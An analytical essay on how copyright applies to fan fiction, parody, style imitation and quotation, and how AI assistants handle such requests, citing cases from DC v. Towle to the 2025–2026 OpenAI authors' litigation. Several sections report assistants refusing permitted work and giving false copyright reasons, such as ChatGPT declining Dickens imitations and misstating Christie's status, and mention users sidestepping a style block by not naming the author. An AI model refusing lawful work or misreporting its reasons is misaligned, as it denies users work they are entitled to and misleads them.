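Mark Towle's garage built replicas of the Batmobile from the 1966 television series and the 1989 film. DC Comics sued him, and in September 2015 a federal appeals court held that the Batmobile was a protected character and the replicas were unauthorised derivative works, according to Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *DC Comics v. Towle*. Towle had copied no storyline, so an owner can have rights in a character apart from any plot.

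To be protected under the court's three-part test, as summarised by JD Supra, a character must have physical as well as conceptual qualities. It must be "sufficiently delineated" to be recognisable whenever it appears, even if its appearance changes. It must also be especially distinctive, with some unique elements of expression, so a stock character doesn't qualify. Jenner & Block (2015) give James Bond and Godzilla as earlier examples of protected characters. Bond's qualities stay constant whoever plays him, and Godzilla remains the same fire-breathing dinosaur whether he is attacking people or helping them.

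Mondaq (2015) describes this as a test for nonliterary characters. A character who exists only in prose has no fixed appearance, and courts mostly ask how fully the author developed him. In 1954, the same appeals court suggested a much stricter standard in a case about Sam Spade, the detective in *The Maltese Falcon*. It thought a character might be protected only if he "constitutes the story being told", and Spade didn't. Under either approach, nobody owns the wise old wizard who trains a farm boy. An assistant that refuses to write about him because he resembles Gandalf is making a false refusal. (Some characters' names are also trademarks, which is a separate question.)

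Copyright in a character can also expire in stages. In *Klinger v. Conan Doyle Estate*, the editor of a collection of new Sherlock Holmes stories refused to pay the estate for a licence. Most of Arthur Conan Doyle's stories were already in the American public domain, but ten were not, and the estate argued that Holmes stayed protected until the last copyright expired. In 2014, an appeals court ruled that writers could use Holmes and Watson as the older stories described them, and that the estate could claim only the original features added in the last ten.

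The last Sherlock Holmes stories entered the American public domain in 2023, so refusing to write about Holmes on copyright grounds is now a mistake. Hercule Poirot is only partly in the public domain, as Holmes was in 2014. He first appeared in *The Mysterious Affair at Styles* in 1920, and an American may write new stories about the Poirot of the 1920s but should avoid distinctive details that Agatha Christie added in later novels. A careful assistant could offer to write a story within those limits. In Britain, Christie's books are still under copyright, so the same story would be a doubtful case.

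### Sequels in court

In 2009, the Swedish writer Fredrik Colting published *60 Years Later*, in which a 76-year-old "Mr. C", plainly Holden Caulfield from *The Catcher in the Rye*, escapes from a nursing home. J. D. Salinger sued. Colting said the book was a critical commentary on Salinger and his hero, but a federal judge in New York saw little criticism in it and blocked publication in the United States. In 2010, an appeals court set her order aside because she had assumed that Salinger would suffer irreparable harm without examining whether he would, but it agreed that he would probably defeat Colting's fair use defense. The parties later settled.

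The defendants in *Paramount v. Axanar* were much more clearly fans. Axanar Productions had released a short *Star Trek* film free online and raised more than $1 million for a full-length one. In January 2017, the judge ruled that the filmmakers could not claim fair use, because they had worked hard to match *Star Trek* in every detail and stood to benefit from the project even without selling tickets. The close match pleased other fans but left little that was transformative. The judge left it to a jury to decide whether the films were similar enough to infringe, but the parties settled before the trial.

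The Organization for Transformative Works, the nonprofit that runs the fan fiction site Archive of Our Own, argues that non-commercial fan fiction is generally fair use. In its view, fan writers add new meaning, use only part of the original, and earn nothing from their stories, which don't replace the books. The last point is especially persuasive because a 5,000-word romance about two minor characters is a poor substitute for the novel they come from, and many people who read such stories have already bought every book in the series.

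The two cases don't refute this argument, because Colting was selling a book and Axanar had raised a large budget, but they do show that calling a work transformative isn't enough. A story that reimagines a villain's childhood to question the original's morality has a better defence than one that adds another adventure in the same spirit. A lot of fan fiction does the latter, and its best defence is that it is free and harms no market.

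That argument gets weaker when a company writes the story. The user may want it only for fun, but the developer may be charging for a subscription. Class Plaintiffs' *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), filed by authors suing OpenAI, cites a 1991 decision against Kinko's, a chain of copy shops. The court held that fair use did not protect Kinko's copying of course packets, even though the students who bought them used them for education. The memorandum cites the case in an argument about downloading books, but a rights holder could say much the same about commissioned fan fiction. A decent reply is that Kinko's reproduced whole chapters, while an assistant writes new text. No court has had to choose between these positions.

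Owners' attitudes matter too. J. K. Rowling's agents have said that she doesn't object to non-commercial fan fiction, while George R. R. Martin has asked his readers not to write it. During the Axanar dispute, Paramount and CBS published guidelines for fan films that limited their length and budget. Tolerance isn't always a licence, and an owner can withdraw it, but refusing to write a story the author openly welcomes protects nobody. European users may have a firmer basis than tolerance. When Germany adopted its pastiche exception in 2021, the government's explanatory notes gave fan fiction as an example.

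### The ruling on *A Game of Thrones*

On 27 October 2025, Judge Sidney Stein let a group of authors, including George R.R. Martin, pursue a claim that ChatGPT's outputs infringed their novels. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Can't Nix Claims ChatGPT Outputs Infringe Copyrights* (2025) reports that he relied on ChatGPT's detailed summary of Martin's *A Game of Thrones* and its outline for an alternative sequel.

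OpenAI had asked him to dismiss the claim before trial, when a judge takes the plaintiffs' allegations as true and decides only whether they could amount to infringement. The plaintiffs alleged that OpenAI had access to their novels and that ChatGPT based its outputs on them, which was enough to show copying. The harder question was whether the outputs were substantially similar to the novels. According to Saul Ewing's *Class of Authors Can Pursue Copyright Infringement Claims Against OpenAI in SDNY*, courts normally ask whether an ordinary observer would conclude that one work was copied from the other. For a novel that mixes protected elements with stock themes and characters, they apply a stricter "more discerning observer" test, which discounts the unprotected parts.

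Judge Stein held that a reasonable jury could find both outputs similar enough even under the stricter test. Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025) explains that the summary conveyed the novel's feel by "parroting the plot, characters, and themes", and that the outline took protected elements of setting, plot and character. He distinguished these outputs from summaries of *New York Times* articles in a related case, which repeated only unprotected content in a different style and structure. Since the authors needed only some outputs that could infringe, he didn't have to examine the rest. He remarked that most of the others were "significantly less detailed", according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Is Winter Coming for OpenAI?*.

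He did not find that any output infringed, and he wrote that nothing in his opinion was "intended to suggest a view" on fair use, Law360 reports. Most fan stories use the original's characters and setting, so if an outline of a sequel can be substantially similar to a novel, a finished fan story often will be too. Whether the story is lawful then depends on fair use.

In *Copyright Winter is Coming (to Wikipedia?)*, the law professor Matthew Sag reads the ruling as suggesting that short summaries of popular novels very likely infringe unless they are fair use, and he calls this an assault on the distinction between ideas and expression. Techdirt's *Book Reports Potentially Copyright Infringing, Thanks To Court Attacks On LLMs* objects that schoolchildren write such summaries all the time. Sag is right that the reasoning could apply to many Wikipedia articles, but fair use would probably protect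 most of them. The judge's remark about less detailed outputs also suggests that a one-paragraph plot summary is safer than a chapter-by-chapter account.

In September 2026, both sides asked for judgment without a trial. In its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), OpenAI argues that even if some summaries and outlines infringed, nobody would treat them as substitutes for the novels. It compares them to the free plot summaries on Wikipedia and Goodreads, and notes that Martin's own website links to chapter-by-chapter summaries of his books. OpenAI also says that any claim about a particular output would need its own analysis, which Judge Stein need not undertake to decide whether training was fair use. The authors ask him to rule on the downloading and distribution of copies of their books and on training with those copies, but not on the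 outlines.

He could therefore decide the main dispute without clarifying how the law applies to generated sequels. On 6 November, he accepted 56 briefs from outside groups (Hendrix, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, 2026). By 24 November, the parties had finished their written arguments but had no hearing date (Authors Guild, *Fair Use Goes to the Judge*, 2026).

### What assistants do with these requests

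The lawsuit contains some of the better evidence that assistants have written fan fiction, or at least planned it. The authors who sued complained about a sequel outline that ChatGPT had produced. Some version of ChatGPT therefore fulfilled such a request, but the outline doesn't show how many similar requests it refused.

OpenAI's published rule on creators doesn't mention fan fiction. In its court filing, OpenAI says it trains its models "to recognize and refuse requests for copyrighted content", and that this training was very successful in internal tests. It describes the training as a way to stop models from reciting memorised text, so it shouldn't affect new stories with existing characters. But a fan asking for a new story may name the same novel as someone asking for its text, so the model could learn to refuse both. OpenAI hasn't published its training examples or a figure for how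 often its models refuse fan fiction for this reason.

Some people at OpenAI have been openly enthusiastic about machine-written sequels. According to the plaintiffs' filing, Tarun Gogineni, who led work on the models' writing, posted in 2025 that his "research mission" was to have GPT write the last two books of Martin's series. Martin had sued nearly two years earlier. An employee's posts aren't company policy, and these may have been partly a joke, but they are hard to reconcile with OpenAI regarding every sequel as forbidden.

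Anthropic's constitution for Claude generally supports lawful uses of existing works but doesn't mention fan fiction. The system prompt Anthropic published for Claude 4 in May 2025 was more encouraging, since it said Claude was happy to write about fictional characters and should be wary of real public figures. It didn't distinguish between characters the user had invented and those that belonged to someone else.

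No published test appears to measure how often current assistants refuse fan fiction on copyright grounds. The 2024 experiments on books and lyrics tested requests for existing text. *Nine Ways to Break Copyright Law and Why Our LLM Won’t* (Sen Sharma, Sanyal and colleagues, 2025) treats fan fiction as an infringement risk to train against, "even if transformative or non-commercial". Forum complaints can't establish the refusal rate either, because people whose assistant wrote the story have little reason to post about it, and screenshots of refusals rarely show the whole conversation or the model version.

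### When the objection is to sex or violence

A lot of fan fiction is sexually explicit, and an assistant may refuse it for reasons unrelated to copyright. Under the October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the assistant should not write erotica or extreme gore unless the context makes it appropriate. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a steamy story about two people on a train, and the assistant writes a romantic version without the explicit details, even though neither character comes from an existing work.

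OpenAI can relax this rule, but not the one on creators' rights, for a particular product or for adult users through its own system messages. It said in the same document that it was exploring ways to do so. Letting adults request explicit stories would therefore remove one obstacle for fan writers, but the rule on creators' rights would still apply.

A user can test whether copyright caused a refusal by keeping the plot and replacing the characters with invented ones. If the assistant still declines, copyright is probably not the reason. If it now agrees, the original characters mattered, but not necessarily because of copyright. Many popular characters are schoolchildren, for example, and an assistant should refuse to write sexual scenes about them regardless of who owns the books. The user can also keep the original characters and ask for a harmless scene, such as one in which they make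 dinner. If the assistant cites copyright for that too, it is objecting to the characters themselves.

### One request in four versions

Suppose a fan of *A Game of Thrones* asks an assistant for a story about Arya Stark.

In the first version, she wants a new plot in which Arya is stranded in a fishing village and works out who has been stealing from the boats. The story takes a well-developed character and some of Martin's setting, but none of his plot or wording. It is probably a derivative work, but the fan has a reasonable fair use argument if she only wants to read it or share it for free. A lawyer for Martin would disagree, so a refusal isn't plainly false. It would still be a poor choice, because the story competes with nothing Martin sells and the developer is unlikely to be sued over it.

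In the second version, she wants an existing scene retold. Martin describes the execution of Arya's father from Arya's point of view, and the fan asks for it from her sister Sansa's. The story now also copies the order of events and perhaps the dialogue, so how much it adds becomes important. If Sansa's thoughts change the meaning of the scene, the fan's argument may be almost as good as before, but if the assistant paraphrases Martin line by line and changes the pronouns, the result is close to an unlicensed abridgement. The assistant could write the scene with new dialogue, which would satisfy most fans and avoid most of the problem. Some retellings are parodies, and those have a stronger defence.

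In the third version, she pastes in the first page of a chapter and asks the assistant to continue in Martin's wording. If she means the words he actually wrote, the assistant should refuse anything beyond a short quotation. The authors' expert tested OpenAI's models in a similar way, giving them passages from the authors' books and telling them to continue word for word. OpenAI says that he got protected text in only 0.53% of more than 5.3 million attempts, using methods that don't work in ChatGPT, but his longest result was 1,899 consecutive words of *A Game of Thrones*. The models he tested date from 2024 or earlier.

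She may only want new sentences that sound like Martin's. Her request is then much like the first version, with the added risk that the model accidentally reproduces text it has memorised. An output filter suits that risk well. OpenAI describes one that checks text as the model writes it against passages the company found its models likely to recite. Such a filter could stop a copied paragraph without blocking the new story around it, whereas a refusal at the start blocks both. The Model Spec's exception for pasted text wouldn't help her, because a continuation is new material.

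In the fourth version, she wants a full-length sequel to sell as an e-book. The writing could stay almost the same, but her legal position is far worse. Martin has long planned to finish the series himself, and the right to publish or license sequels is one of the most valuable things he owns. Salinger's case supports the same conclusion, as does that of Demetrious Polychron, who published his own sequel to *The Lord of the Rings*. In 2023, a federal court in California ordered him to stop selling it and destroy his copies. An assistant would probably be right to decline to write the book, though it could still help her turn the idea into a novel with her own characters and world.

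The assistant often can't tell the first version from the fourth, because she doesn't have to mention her plans. She could also ask for twenty free stories and sell them as a collection. Refusing every fan to stop her would be excessive, since she decides whether to publish, not the assistant. A developer could reasonably have the assistant refuse when a user states a plan to sell, and perhaps when a user asks for a complete novel.

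If the fan had asked for Sherlock Holmes instead of Arya Stark, all four versions would be lawful in the United States and Britain. She could even sell the pages that repeat Conan Doyle word for word.

### Fan writers who don't want the help

Many fan writers dislike AI-generated fan fiction because companies collected stories they had posted for other fans and used them to train commercial products without asking. Their objection has little to do with the rights of novelists like Martin. In December 2022, the Organization for Transformative Works took steps to keep Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages, from copying its archive. In 2025, someone uploaded a dataset of about 12.6 million works from the archive to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, and the organization demanded its removal. Some writers have since hidden their stories from anyone without an account.

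Others object to the AI-generated stories themselves. Fan writers swap stories, comments and encouragement for free, and they are harder to find on a site full of quickly generated text. But the archive hasn't banned AI-assisted works, partly because its rules protect a very wide range of fan writing and its volunteers would struggle to tell which stories a machine had written.

The usual legal case for fan fiction depends on its being non-commercial, so a fan writer can coherently defend a free story that borrows someone else's characters while objecting to a paid product trained on that story. Critics sometimes call this inconsistent, which isn't quite fair. But the objection is mainly about training, and refusing to write about Arya doesn't remove anyone's work from the model or pay anyone for it.

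But some people would have no story without an assistant's help. Someone with dyslexia, or someone writing in her third language, may have had a plot in mind for years and been unable to write it. If she never posts the story, it does other fan writers no harm and gives Martin very little reason to object. People who do post such stories could label them, so that readers who want only human writing can avoid them.

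## How do assistants treat parody and imitation of style?

In *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* (1865), the Mad Hatter sings "Twinkle, twinkle, little bat! How I wonder what you're at!" Lewis Carroll was parodying a poem Jane Taylor published in 1806, and seven of his ten words match hers in the same positions. The joke depends on these shared words, because a reader who doesn't recognise the nursery rhyme sees only an odd remark about a bat.

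A fan story can avoid the original wording, but a parody usually has to keep some of its target's names, rhythms and best-known phrases, which a model may have learned to associate with copying. A request for a song parody also resembles a request for the original lyrics, because both will include the song's title and probably the word "lyrics".

If an assistant declines to write a parody, the model itself is a more likely cause than a text-matching filter. Carroll never repeats more than four of Taylor's words in a row, so a filter that looks for runs of eight would miss his couplet. A looser filter that tolerated single-word differences would match the first eight words, but that is far short of the 160 characters Mueller and colleagues required.

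### Parody and satire in American courts

In 1989, the rap group 2 Live Crew released a version of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman" after the song's publisher, Acuff-Rose, refused them a licence. They kept the opening line and the bass riff but replaced Orbison's admiration with crude insults. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), the Supreme Court unanimously held that a commercial parody like this could be fair use.

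The Court reasoned that a parody has to imitate a work to comment on it, so it has a reason to borrow. A satire that uses the work to mock something else needs some further justification, because it could have used other material. A parodist may even take the most famous part of the original, since that is what the audience will recognise. Lost sales count against a parody if people buy it as a substitute for the original, but not if its ridicule puts them off the original, as a harsh review might. The Court left open whether 2 Live Crew had repeated the riff too often, and the parties later settled.

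A parody doesn't have to be funny. Alice Randall's novel *The Wind Done Gone* retells *Gone with the Wind* from the point of view of Scarlett O'Hara's enslaved half-sister, using Margaret Mitchell's characters and several of her scenes. In *Suntrust v. Houghton Mifflin* (2001), a federal appeals court lifted a ban on the book. The court thought a fair use defence would probably succeed because Randall was attacking Mitchell's picture of slavery. An assistant that recognised parody only by its jokes would not recognise a request for a book like Randall's as parody.

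The owners of Dr. Seuss's copyrights have twice won against books that borrowed from him without mocking him. The first, *The Cat NOT in the Hat!*, recounted O. J. Simpson's murder trial in Seuss-like verse, and an appeals court held in 1997 that it ridiculed the trial, not Seuss. The second, *Oh, the Places You'll Boldly Go!*, put the crew of *Star Trek* into close copies of his drawings. In *Dr. Seuss v. ComicMix* (2020), the same court found no criticism of Seuss in the book and noted that the publisher had aimed it at the graduation-gift market, where the original sells well.

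*Warhol v. Goldsmith* (2023) made satire harder to defend, though the case wasn't about parody. Andy Warhol had based a series of portraits of the musician Prince on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. In 2016, his foundation licensed one of the portraits to a magazine for a commemorative issue about Prince. The Supreme Court held that the first fair-use factor favoured Goldsmith, because she also licensed her photographs to magazines for stories about Prince. A new meaning was not enough when the portrait served much the same commercial purpose as the photograph. The majority relied on *Campbell* and treated commentary on the original as a strong justification for borrowing, though not the only one.

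For American users, the strength of a parody argument depends largely on what the joke is about. If a user asks for a Dr. Seuss story in which the two children sue the Cat for trespass, the joke is about the book, and she has a good parody argument. If she asks for a story in which the Cat runs for Congress, she may be using him only to make fun of politicians. Refusing the second request is easier to defend, although a few private verses would hardly compete with the original. Many users want both kinds of joke or haven't decided which they want.

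### The British and European exceptions

Since October 2014, British law has permitted "fair dealing" with a work for caricature, parody or pastiche, and a contract can't take that right away. The use still has to be fair, which depends partly on how much the user takes and whether the result competes with the original. Being funny isn't enough. In 2022, an English court rejected the defence for a dinner show that used the characters from the sitcom *Only Fools and Horses* and imitated its comedy with little comment on it or anything else.

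The main European case on parody began in 2011, when Johan Deckmyn, a Flemish nationalist politician, handed out calendars with a cover based on a well-known comic book. The original showed a character scattering coins to a crowd. In Deckmyn's version, the mayor of Ghent scattered the coins, and the people picking them up wore veils or had dark skin.

In *Deckmyn* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a parody must evoke an existing work while being noticeably different from it, and must express humour or mockery. It doesn't have to mock the work it borrows from, so the Seuss-style book about the Simpson trial might have counted as a parody in Europe. But national courts must strike a fair balance between the parodist and the copyright owner. The Court recognised that an owner has a legitimate interest in not being associated with a discriminatory message.

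In April 2026, the Court of Justice of the European Union defined pastiche separately from caricature and parody. The dispute was over a two-second sample of Kraftwerk's "Metall auf Metall", which the makers of a 1997 rap song had looped. An adviser to the Court had seen no need to distinguish the three terms, according to The IPKat's *CJEU delivers pastiche-style judgment on … pastiche* (2026). The Court's press release, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the exception for ‘pastiche’* (2026), says the required artistic dialogue with the original can take the form of "an overt stylistic imitation", a tribute, or humorous or critical engagement, so a pastiche doesn't have to be funny.

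The Court limited pastiche to only some kinds of creative reuse. It excluded plagiarism and hidden imitations, and it required that someone who knows the original be able to recognise the borrowing as pastiche. Nobody has to prove what the borrower intended. This may help users of AI assistants, since a court would not have to ask whether a model can intend anything. *From Sampling to Generative AI* (2026), a commentary on the case, argues that the exception may cover some AI outputs, but that the general limits on EU exceptions, which protect the owner's normal exploitation of the work, may restrict this.

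The Court left Germany's Federal Court of Justice to decide the Kraftwerk dispute, and that court doesn't appear to have given its final ruling yet. The sampler seems more likely to win, because the German judges had already noted findings that the rap song engages artistically with the original. British courts may take the Court's judgment into account but don't have to follow it.

### New words for "I Will Survive"

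A woman planning a colleague's retirement party asks an assistant for comic new words to "I Will Survive", replacing the faithless lover with the office printer her colleague has struggled with for ten years. The song is under copyright, but copyright law treats the various elements of her request differently.

| Element | Does copyright protect it? | Would a text assistant reproduce it? |
|---|---|---|
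| The tune | Yes | No, unless it writes out notes |
| The original words | Yes, apart from the title and very short stock phrases | Only the phrases it keeps for the joke |
| The metre and rhyme scheme | Generally not by themselves | Yes |
| The general idea of recovering from a bad relationship | No | Yes, with a printer |
| The new words about the printer | They aren't the songwriters' words | It writes them |

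The assistant would mostly reproduce elements that nobody owns. It might keep the title at the end of each chorus and echo a few words of the opening line so that guests recognise the song. The assistant won't have copied any of the music, since the tune comes in only when they sing, but she may need permission for it if she later posts a video of the performance.

An American court considered almost exactly this kind of text in 1964. *Mad* magazine had printed comic lyrics, without music, and told readers to sing them to the tunes of well-known songs, including several by Irving Berlin. The songs' owners sued over 25 songs, and the trial judge ruled for *Mad* on 23. The appeals court agreed, and doubted that even Berlin could claim a "property interest in iambic pentameter". Most of *Mad*'s lyrics made fun of modern life rather than the songs, so they were closer to the printer song than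 to 2 Live Crew's.

The decision is older than *Campbell*, and a music publisher would point out that the printer song isn't aimed at "I Will Survive". That objection would be serious if the new version followed the original line by line and changed only a few nouns. But if nearly all the words are new, the song copies little protected text, and she may not even need fair use. In the EU, she could also rely on the parody exception, which doesn't require her to mock the original song. Declining her request would be a false refusal, or very close to one.

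Refusal would be partly correct if she also asked for the original lyrics beside the new ones, to check that they fit. The assistant would then be reproducing a whole protected song, one of those that the music publishers accuse Claude of copying. It could instead give her the number of syllables in each line and mark the stresses, so that she could check the fit without the original lyrics.

The assistant can easily misread the original request. A ban on lyrics "in any form", like the one in Claude's extracted search instructions, might discourage it from using even the title phrase. No one seems to have published a measurement of how often assistants refuse parodies. Sen Sharma and colleagues included parody in the 252 American court cases they collected to teach a model about fair use, but they grouped it with satire under the label "Parody/Satire". American judges treat the two differently,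 so the model could learn the difference only from the text of the cases.

### Does anyone own a style?

Copyright protects particular expression, and a style is generally too abstract to qualify. Anyone may imitate Hemingway's short, plain sentences and write about his subjects, such as fishing and disappointment. For many years, people entered an annual contest to write the best bad imitation of him.

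But an imitation can copy more than style. In 1987, a federal judge in New York ruled against the makers of a film poster that resembled Saul Steinberg's *New Yorker* cover showing the world as seen from Ninth Avenue. He called style "one ingredient of 'expression'", and the poster had also copied details of Steinberg's buildings. By the same reasoning, a story in Hemingway's style is lawful unless it copies his sentences or closely follows a sequence of his scenes.

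Some designers of copyright safeguards treat imitation itself as a warning sign. Sen Sharma and colleagues list stylistic imitation among nine infringement risks and built about a thousand training prompts for each. Their system flags prompts that may involve copyrighted material and then searches the web for the material's copyright status. If a prompt names a living novelist, the search will find that her books are under copyright, but that doesn't establish that she owns her style. They train the model to offer a lawful alternative in such cases instead of simply refusing, which limits the harm of a mistaken flag.

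Some reasons to discourage imitation also have nothing to do with copyright. An illustrator who spent twenty years developing a recognisable look may lose commissions to a machine that produces it in seconds. Human imitators have always existed, but they needed time and talent. *ChatGPT has quietly stopped writing like your favourite author* (The Next Web, 2026) quotes the law professor Robert Brauneis as saying that nobody could previously imitate personal styles so well and so cheaply. A developer may reasonably act on that concern, but if its assistant tells users that copyright forbids the imitation, that explanation is false.

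### OpenAI's rule on living artists

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) states that the image generator launched that March includes an added refusal for requests in the style of a living artist. The addendum calls this a "conservative approach" and attributes it to concerns in the creative community, but doesn't claim that the law required it. DALL·E 3, OpenAI's image model from 2023, also declined to imitate living artists.

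The rule makes more sense as protection for working artists, who can still lose commissions, than as a way to enforce copyright, which lasts for decades after an artist's death. Under the rule, a user could ask for a picture in the style of someone who died last year, whose works will stay under copyright for most of the century, but not in the style of a living artist who has given all her work to the public domain.

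According to The Decoder's *OpenAI blocks artist names in image prompts but allows studio styles*, OpenAI said it blocked the styles of "individual living artists" but permitted broader studio styles. Users soon found that ChatGPT didn't follow this rule reliably. Many had asked for pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio. In The Decoder's tests, ChatGPT produced some Ghibli-style pictures and refused others with a warning about copyright.

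Those refusals contradicted OpenAI's stated policy, so they look like errors by the model. If ChatGPT had declined a request that named Hayao Miyazaki, the studio's co-founder, it would have been following the policy, even though a picture in his style might have looked the same as one in the studio's. In another user's test, which Best of AI summarises, ChatGPT declined to imitate Andy Warhol, who died in 1987, and agreed to imitate Jeff Koons, who was alive. Both answers were the opposite of what the policy required, but one test can't show how often this happened.

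OpenAI measured excessive refusals by the image generator across all its policies together, but gave no separate figure for artists' styles. On a difficult set of prompts from outside testers, the filters alone let through 94.1% of acceptable requests. When OpenAI added the chat model's own refusals, that figure fell to 85.6%, while the share of safe outcomes rose from 95.5% to 97.1%. On prompts meant to resemble everyday use, 99.3% of acceptable requests got through with both safeguards. OpenAI defined an acceptable request as one that its own policies allow, so the test would count a refusal to imitate a living painter as correct even if the picture were lawful.

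The rule is probably still in force in some form, though this is harder to establish. OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced that it dropped the rule. *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) doesn't mention artists' styles, but it says that the new generator's safeguards have the same foundations as the previous version's. That suggests the rule still applies but doesn't confirm it.

### When ChatGPT stopped imitating Dickens

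In July 2026, ChatGPT began to decline requests to imitate an author's style. On 15 July, the research outlet No Latency published a test in which ChatGPT refused to imitate living authors but agreed to imitate dead ones. By 27 July, it was declining to imitate dead authors too. Slashdot's *ChatGPT Starts Blocking Direct Requests To Copy an Author's Style* quotes a report by Ars Technica, which asked for imitations of Stephen King, J. K. Rowling, Amy Tan, Ernest Hemingway and Charles Dickens. Each time, ChatGPT offered a piece with some of the author's broad qualities instead.

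Engadget's *ChatGPT is now refusing requests to write in famous authors' styles* reports a similar test with Agatha Christie. ChatGPT said it couldn't closely imitate her style because her works "are still under copyright". That is only partly true in the United States, where her early novels are in the public domain. Even if all her works were protected, this would be a poor reason to decline, because copyright doesn't cover the style of a country-house murder mystery.

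The Next Web concludes from the Christie answer that OpenAI had changed its restriction from living authors to authors still under copyright. Dickens doesn't fit that theory, since his copyrights expired long ago. But ChatGPT wasn't cautious about every old writer. Android Authority's *ChatGPT can no longer help rip off your favorite author* (2026) found that it would rewrite the opening of the *Odyssey* in the style of Shakespeare or Christopher Marlowe, but not in King's.

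OpenAI didn't answer Ars Technica's questions. Its published Model Spec contained no rule against imitating an author's style in text, and its summary of the August 2026 update doesn't mention one. Still, the change was quick, and ChatGPT's wording was very similar across testers, which suggests that OpenAI intended at least part of it. The most plausible explanation is that OpenAI trained or instructed ChatGPT to avoid close imitation of named authors, and that the model then applied this to Dickens and supplied its own legal reason for Christie. If so, the refusal to imitate King is a policy choice and the Dickens refusal may be an error, but an outsider can't confirm either.

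These answers were also only partial refusals. After declining to copy King, ChatGPT gave Android Authority a version of the *Odyssey* with creeping dread and chatty narration, and said that it captured "the hallmarks of his style". Engadget thought the refusal looked more like a disclaimer. Hajdari (2026), in *Copyright win*, describes a 750-word story that ChatGPT offered in place of a John Steinbeck imitation, but reports that early testers often found such substitutes flat. Broad qualities such as "economic hardship" would be little use in a parody of Steinbeck, because the humour depends on exaggerating his particular habits.

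Hajdari also notes that users may get around the restriction by describing an author's style without naming the author. The resulting text is much the same, but its source is less obvious. In Europe, this could weaken the user's legal position if the text borrowed protected elements, because the pastiche exception covers only open imitation. Labelling a story "after Agatha Christie" is also more honest with readers.

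In No Latency's test, Google's Gemini imitated living authors without any caveat, and Perplexity refused. The Next Web says Claude and Microsoft's Copilot complied with caveats in the test, whereas bzh.life's *Як Кінг уже не напише*, a Ukrainian report, says they sometimes substituted broader stylistic traits. The test covered 35 first responses from five assistants, and bzh.life warns that results may vary with the model version, subscription, region and date. The responses show that the companies' products behaved differently in July 2026, but there are far too few to estimate a refusal rate for any of them.

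## Why do assistants refuse to quote or work on a text for criticism?

A critic who quotes a work to discuss it is usually in an easier legal position than a parodist who borrows from it to mock it. The American fair use statute lists criticism, comment, teaching and scholarship among the purposes that can justify copying. The Berne Convention, the copyright treaty that binds nearly every country, requires its members to permit quotation from published works. Yet assistants sometimes decline to quote from a modern book at all, or even to pick out one sentence from a paragraph the user has just pasted in.

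### How much may a critic quote?

In 1979, *The Nation* obtained the manuscript of Gerald Ford's memoirs before publication and ran an article of about 2,250 words on it. The article quoted roughly 300 of the manuscript's 200,000 words, including parts of Ford's account of pardoning Richard Nixon. *Time*, which had agreed to pay $25,000 to print excerpts first, then cancelled and withheld half the money. In *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985), the Supreme Court held that the quotations were not fair use because they came from the heart of the book and *The Nation* had taken away Ford's chance to publish first.

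A year later, in *Maxtone-Graham v. Burtchaell* (1986), a federal appeals court ruled for a critic who had quoted far more. James Burtchaell, a Catholic priest, wrote an attack on abortion that used 4.3% of the words in Katrina Maxtone-Graham's book of interviews with women about unwanted pregnancies, although she had refused him permission. The court held that this was fair use because he quoted the interviews to argue with them and his book was no substitute for hers. *The Nation* had taken about 0.15% of Ford's manuscript, so any word limit high enough to allow Burtchaell's quotations would also have allowed *The Nation*'s article.

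European law puts more weight on the quotation's purpose. The leading case is *Spiegel Online* (2019), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union. Volker Beck, a German politician, claimed that an editor had distorted an essay he wrote in the 1980s. The news site Spiegel Online disagreed and linked to his manuscript and the printed version so that readers could compare them. The Court accepted that a link can be a form of quotation. As Mueller and colleagues explain, a quotation has to illustrate an assertion, defend an opinion or allow "an intellectual comparison" with the quoting person's own words. The Court applied the same test in *Pelham*, an earlier stage of the Kraftwerk sampling dispute, decided the same day.

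According to IPPT's *Author’s consent not required when using work*, the exception also requires that the quotation follow fair practice, go no further than its purpose justifies, and come from a work already lawfully public. Vinge's *Exclusive rights and the freedom of information*, a law firm's note on the case, adds that the quoted material must be secondary to the user's own statements.

Lawyers disagree about how closely the quotation and the comment must be joined. Mueller and colleagues read the cases as requiring a new text with the quotation embedded in it, and point out that quotation marks alone are not enough. Wolters Kluwer's *Reflections on the CJEU's judgment in Spiegel Online* takes a looser view. On this reading, the Court requires an intellectual link between the quoted work and the user's reflections, but the reflections need not form an original work, and the user may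 sometimes quote a whole work.

If a reviewer asks an assistant for two sentences from a novel and puts them into her review an hour later, her review qualifies as quotation under the stricter reading, but a reply containing only those sentences doesn't. Under the looser reading, her plan to use them in a review might be enough, but the assistant hasn't seen that plan. The assistant can improve its position under either reading by using the sentences to make a point about the novel. No court appears to have decided whether commentary written by a model counts as the user's own.

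A request without context also doesn't show why the user wants the text. "Give me the last four lines of that poem" could come from a reviewer, a student or someone who wants to print them on tea towels. Most people don't give a reason because they have never needed to give one to look something up in a book.

### Recalled, retrieved and supplied text

A passage in a conversation can come from the model's training, a web search, or the user.

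Quoting from memory is the riskiest kind of request, because the model may reproduce protected text that the user didn't have, or misremember the words and give a critic a false quotation. In one of Mueller and colleagues' examples, GPT-4 was asked for a sad situation from the self-help book *You Can Heal Your Life*, with as much quoted text as possible. It replied that it couldn't provide verbatim quotes because the book is copyrighted, and it offered a summary. It was reasonable to withhold that much text, but the reason GPT-4 gave would rule out quoting even a single sentence. All the prompts in that study asked for as much text as possible, so we can't tell from its refusal rates how the models would have treated a reviewer who wanted one line.

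When the model finds a page by search, it can copy the words accurately and link to the source. The main risk is then to the publisher, because a long extract may save the user a visit to the page. The page may also be an unauthorised copy. Strict limits on quoting search results, like the fifteen-word rule in Claude's extracted instructions, respond to these risks, but they also apply to a critic who needs to quote twenty words.

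Text that a user has pasted in carries the least risk, since she already has it. She might publish a translation or rewrite without permission, but that would be her decision, and analysing the passage takes nothing from the author. OpenAI recognised this when it made an exception for user-supplied text in its Model Spec.

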